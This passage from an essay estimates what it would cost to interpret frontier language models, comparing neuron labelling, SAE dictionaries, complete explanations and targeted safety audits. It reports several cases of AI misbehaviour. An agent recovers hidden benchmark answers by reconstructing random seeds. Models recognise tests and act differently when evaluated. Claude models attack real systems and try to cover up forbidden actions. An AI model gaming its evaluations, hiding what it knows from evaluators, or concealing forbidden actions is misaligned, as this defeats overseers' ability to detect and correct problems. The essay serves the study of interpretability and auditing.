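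An agent can also reach a right answer by a bad method. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, Astra tried to reconstruct the random numbers used to create a network's starting weights, and it succeeded on 15 of 25 instances. It could then recover hidden answers without solving the intended problem. The researchers had to rebuild those tasks, and a second language model reviewed the record of every attempt. Khan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. It tested its explanation by intervening on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

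### How checking grows

A team can estimate how reliable a batch of explanations is with almost the same amount of checking, however large the batch. If 20% of an agent's labels are wrong, a random sample of about 250 is enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, whether the agent wrote ten thousand labels or ten million. Finding the two million wrong labels in the larger batch would mean checking all ten million, so the work of finding every error grows with the number of features.

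Language models can reduce the human effort each check takes. Khan and colleagues had two models grade every description and kept the lower grade, which agreed well with human grades on a small sample. But those models were given the correct answers, which nobody has for a new network.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check for circuit explanations. If an explanation puts two attention heads in the same group, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For every pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, those that control what it writes, running each swap on 40 examples. A circuit with 18 heads has 153 pairs and needs 12,240 runs. A circuit with 64 heads has 2,016 pairs and needs 161,280 runs, which is 13 times as many runs for 3.6 times as many heads. The check tests only the grouping, so a description of what the group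 does could still be wrong.

The work of checking behaviours is harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of them, but a proof can sometimes cover every input at once. In one WEBench task, Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers, each with 128 neurons. It found that about 110 neurons in each had no negative weights or biases and never received negative inputs. For those neurons, max(0, ·) has no effect, so together they reduce to one linear map. Astra passed all 70 instances of the task.

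Anyone can check that argument from the signs of the weights, without using any photographs. The argument also cuts the number of neurons that need separate explanations from 256 to about 36. However, the benchmark's designers had trained some of the neurons to have non-negative weights, and the instructions mentioned this.

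## What understanding a frontier model would cost

A team might want a complete explanation of a frontier model, a labelled inventory of its parts, or answers to a few questions about its safety. The costs of these goals differ by a factor of more than a million, so a budget is of little use until the team has chosen a goal.

### An example model

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The budgets below therefore use an invented model. Its size is at least plausible, because Cammarata describes studying neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

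| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 trillion, of which 300 billion process each token |
| Layers | 100 |
| Width of the residual stream | 10,000 |
| Neurons | 100 million |
| Training computation | 5 × 10^26 operations |

The neuron count follows from the first and third rows. In many recent models, each neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights. At a width of 10,000, each neuron therefore has 30,000 parameters, and 3 trillion parameters divided by 30,000 gives 100 million neurons. This ignores attention and the embeddings, which hold a small share of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model of this size.

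Training on 100 trillion tokens takes six operations per active parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total. The rest of the 5 × 10^26 operations allows for later stages such as reinforcement learning. A real frontier model could easily be three times larger or smaller on any of these measures.

Suppose a rented graphics card does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, and training the model costs about $700 million. For human work, Shah's $250,000 per person-year comes to $125 an hour.

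### An inventory of neurons

Labeling neurons is the cheapest kind of inventory. Choi and colleagues' descriptions cost 4.6 cents each, so describing all 100 million neurons would cost $4.6 million. Khan and colleagues' agent cost 21 to 91 cents per component. At that rate, having an agent run experiments on every neuron would cost $21 million to $91 million.

These prices assume that neurons don't get harder to describe as models grow. Cammarata trained versions of his modified image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and, encouragingly, found them broadly legible throughout. In smaller versions, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

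He also estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

If the same shares hold for the example model, the first attempt at labelling would fail for 4 to 8 million of its 200 million poles. Spending an extra hour of a researcher's time on each would cost $500 million to $1 billion, far more than labelling all the others. The neuron count therefore predicts the cost of a first draft well, but the cost of finishing it depends on a small share of difficult poles that nobody can count in advance.

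### An inventory of features

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure seems to include dead latents, since only about 12 million were live. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Suppose a team wants a dictionary of a billion latents for one layer of the example model. If it trains on 1,200 activations per latent, close to the number of unique activations that Koriagin and colleagues found necessary, it needs 1.2 trillion activations. By the SAE cost formula, the computation is

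12 × 10,000 × 10^9 × 1.2 × 10^12 = 1.44 × 10^26 operations

Training an SAE on one layer would cost $200 million, more than a quarter of the price of training the model. The SAE would have 20 trillion weights, nearly seven times as many as the model. Running the model to produce the activations would add about $1 million, but storing the activations at two bytes per number would take 24 petabytes. Training a separate SAE for each of the 100 layers would cost $20 billion.

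Several changes would reduce the bill:

| Design | One layer | All 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense SAE | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Skipping most arithmetic for inactive latents | $33 million | $3.3 billion |
| Also training on half as many activations | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| Also checking only one of 64 groups of latents | $0.3 million | $26 million |

The second row assumes the full sixfold saving that Gao and colleagues' code allows. The third row scales up their GPT-4 dictionary at the rate they measured, which gives about 590 billion activations for a billion latents. The true number is probably higher, because that dictionary was still improving when training stopped.

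In the last design, a small router selects a group of latents for each activation, much as a mixture-of-experts model selects experts. The encoder then computes values for only that group, a sixty-fourth of the dictionary. The reduction in compute could be much smaller in practice, because common features may have to appear in many groups, which uses up latents. Nobody seems to have tried this design with a billion latents.

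Labeling all 100 billion latents would cost $20 million without checks and $1.3 billion with Paulo and colleagues' two main checks. At 9.3 cents per latent, the highest price in the studies above, it would cost $9.3 billion. So if the cheapest SAE design works, most of the budget would go to checking labels, and further savings on training would barely reduce the total.

Some of those labels would be duplicates, because the same feature often persists through several layers. But a billion latents per layer might not be enough. By Adler and Shavit's argument, a model of this size could compute up to about 170 billion features at 2 bits per parameter.

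### A complete explanation

We don't know the unit cost for any of the five predictors when the goal is to completely explain anything like a frontier model, but we can multiply each count by the closest available unit cost.

Shah guessed that people had spent $2.5 million trying to understand an image classifier. If the classifier had 6.8 million parameters, like InceptionV1, they spent about 37 cents per parameter. At the same rate, the example model would cost $1.1 trillion. AI labour might cut the price a hundredfold, to $11 billion, which is still 16 times the cost of training.

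The estimate based on neurons is similar in size. Each curve detector took about 50 hours, by a rough estimate. If every neuron took that long, the work would take 2.5 million person-years and cost $625 billion.

Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At 12 hours for each satisfying explanation, explaining a million circuits would cost $1.5 billion, and ten million would cost $15 billion. These totals seem low only because satisfying insight is a much lower standard than a complete explanation.

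Effective dimensionality doesn't permit a budget at all, because nobody has measured how many hours a direction in the weights takes to explain.

Nearly all the money would go into finding out what to write, and little into writing it down. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a manual for the model would be 0.75 to 1.35 terabytes long, or about 190 to 340 billion tokens. *Behold Mythos!* gives Claude Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, so having it write that much text would cost $9 million to $17 million. The manual might be several times longer, because English carries less information per character than a compressed file, but writing it would still be a small part of the total cost.

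These totals are guesses about how much work people would do, and there is little reason to think the work would succeed. The example model has about seven billion times as many parameters as the ARC network that nobody has fully explained. Larger SAEs might not help. If Engels and colleagues' formula for Gemma 2 9B held for the example model, an SAE with a billion latents would still leave 19% of the variation in its layer unexplained.

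### Why 98% may not be enough

A team could settle for explaining nearly all of a model's performance. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between interpretability researchers, examines how much would be enough. One common measure compares the loss of three predictors:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss using the explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline might use only word frequencies. If its loss is 7, the model's is 2 and the explanation's is 2.1, the explanation accounts for 4.9/5, or 98%, of the model's improvement over the baseline.

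The sceptic in the dialogue points out that most of this performance comes from simple things such as grammar, which small models also learn. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance only matches GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore score 97% and leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable, which is where new dangers are most likely. He suggests a threshold of about 99% for large models.

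The best explanations of single components fall well short of that. His opponent cites an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. The explanation of this head recovers 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovers only 30–40%.

The opponent doubts that 99% is necessary. The difference between two models may lie in a few crucial places where one is right and the other is wrong, and researchers could study those directly. Replacing part of a network with an explanation can also disturb the other parts, so some of the lost performance may not come from flaws in the explanation. But he agrees that anyone who wants to prove a model safe by listing all its features would probably need about 99.9%.

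Gao and colleagues' dictionary supports the sceptic. Inserting it into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computation, even though the dictionary scored 98.2% against a different baseline. Most of the cost of a complete explanation may therefore come from the last percentage point or two, and no network quantity predicts how much that part will cost.

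### Answering one question

Safety teams often need to answer a much narrower question, such as why a model passed a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with the problem. The team used a steering vector, a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Researchers make one by running the model on two prompts that differ in that concept and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations as it runs weakens the concept. When the team partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being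 tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. For the example model, processing two prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10^15 operations and cost less than a cent. The main expense is the time people spend thinking of the experiment, running it and checking that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

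The team didn't need to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognizes tests, and it learned very little about the rest of the network. For questions like this, parameter and neuron counts are poor predictors of the hours of work. The hours depend more on how many questions researchers ask and how easily they can produce examples of the behaviour. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of active parameters, which determines how much each run requires.

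### What companies do before release

Anthropic now regularly describes this kind of work in its system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with SAE latents, graphs of the influences between features, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

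*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another tool from the same audit. The tool trains one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

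For the example model, the two copies would have 6 trillion weights, less than a third as many as a billion-latent SAE for one layer. After training, writing 10,000 descriptions of 100 tokens each would take about 6 × 10^17 operations, which should cost no more than a few dollars. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

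In April, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview with a section on such "white-box" methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section, reports that the audit used an SAE trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports internal evidence that the model was aware of being tested, but didn't say so, in about 29% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

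The practice continued in June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported internal signs that the model detects when its actions break the rules. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a white-box section in the November card too.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the hours or money that any of these audits took. A rough budget for a similar audit of the example model might be:

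| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training an SAE with 10 million latents on one layer | $20,000 |
| Running the model to produce 12 billion activations | $10,000 |
| Labels with two checks each | $130,000 |
| Ten researchers for two months | $420,000 |
| Total | $580,000 |

A single steering experiment could cost as little as $10,000, which pays for two weeks of one person's time. Fifty people working for three months would cost about $3 million.

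An audit that does too little checking may be worth less than it costs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports similar mistakes in AI, where common methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

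Larger inventories make such mistakes more likely. If a test wrongly links one latent in 1,000 to deception, a search through 10 million latents produces 10,000 false leads. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would help reveal these errors. This would require a second dictionary with its own activations and labels, adding about $160,000 to the budget above.

### Compared with training and with current spending

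The same model can look cheap or hopelessly expensive to understand, depending on the goal:

| Goal | What the cost mainly depends on | Budget | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to selected questions | Number and difficulty of the questions | $10,000 to $3 million | Less than 0.5% |
| Labelled neurons | Neuron count, then the share of hard cases | $5 million to $1.1 billion | 0.7% to 160% |
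| Labelled features in every layer | Chosen dictionary size and price per check | $46 million to $29 billion | 7% to 42 times |
| Complete explanation | Unknown, perhaps the amount of learned structure | $11 billion to $1.1 trillion, if possible at all | 16 to 1,600 times |

No laboratory or funder seems to publish a total for its spending on interpretability, but we can make a rough estimate from the number of researchers. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for his podcast, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. At $250,000 each per year, 200 to 900 researchers would cost $50 million to $225 million a year, not counting computation.

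Computation for the largest public projects probably adds little to this. Even if every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 had been trained on 100 billion activations, training its roughly one trillion weights would have taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, costing about $830,000 at the prices assumed here.

The whole field could therefore afford to label every neuron in the example model, and perhaps every feature if the cheapest SAE designs work. A developer that can spend $700 million on training could afford hundreds of selective audits for the same sum. But a complete explanation would cost $11 billion, about 50 years of the field's spending at the upper estimate, and developers would have replaced the model long before then.

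### The case for trying anyway

Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run. Without one, they add lines that print a few values at a time, and each experiment gives them only a partial and possibly misleading clue. A debugger can show them that several of their assumptions were wrong.

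He also thinks understanding stays useful longer than tricks do. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from current ones.

Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. He proposes starting with weaker tests and gradually making them stricter. He points to progress since the 2022 circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small. In OpenAI's sparse models, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity.

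These models can't simply replace frontier models. At 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, a sparse version of the example model would cost $70 billion to $700 billion to train. Gao plans to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, learn which patterns recur in it, and use them to make the next one easier to explain. If he is right, each part should take fewer hours to explain from one generation to the next, which researchers could test by recording their time. He grants that full understanding "might not even be possible".

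A commenter on his essay thinks that answering selected questions about a large model takes little effort only for people who can accept some uncertainty. A person can't hold all the model's detail in mind, and looking up only the relevant part doesn't solve the problem, because being certain about one behaviour requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. Backup components make this difficult in practice as well as in theory.

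### The case for selective work

Nanda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the field's record. In December 2025 they announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The obstacles they list are features spread across layers, SAE errors that show no sign of disappearing, components that compensate for one another, and agents whose behaviour depends on long chains of actions. They also see no indication that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough for frontier use.

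They propose to judge research by its results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that resemble those future models will pose. One example is finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. They regret spending much of 2024 improving SAE reconstruction, because they couldn't tell from a lower error what anyone could do with the result. When they tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as building classifiers that work on unfamiliar data, the results were mostly disappointing. SAEs were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

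Nanda and colleagues don't rule out complete understanding, and they want some people to keep working on it, but they claim that an additional researcher will probably achieve more elsewhere. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda went further and described the most ambitious version of the project as probably dead.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 agenda for safety research called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected to the new approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be useful, and that demanding practical results within ten years steers people away from fundamental science.

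Given the budgets, Nanda and colleagues have the stronger argument for any model that a company plans to release soon. A company can afford to answer selected questions, and Sonnet 4.5's developer learned something new from such an answer before release. Gao's argument is stronger for the long run, because selective methods may fail against a model that hides its reasoning well. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a similar trade-off, rating complete understanding low in scalability but high in robustness to deception, and selective work high in scalability but only medium in robustness.

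### Amodei's target

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would dependably diagnose advanced models, like a medical scan. Neither result would be a complete explanation, but a scan has to find problems nobody has asked about, which requires more than answering selected questions.

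The target is now close, and Anthropic has changed its approach. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

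That second use is very different from Amodei's scan, because the investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. White-box audits were already routine, but they hadn't removed the uncertainty.

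It would be hard to prove that Anthropic had met the target, since nobody can count the problems an audit misses. Researchers can get around this by planting problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it, some with interpretability tools, and multiple teams found it. Repeating the exercise with many different flaws would give a detection rate and a cost per flaw found, though flaws that arise naturally in training may be harder to find than planted ones.
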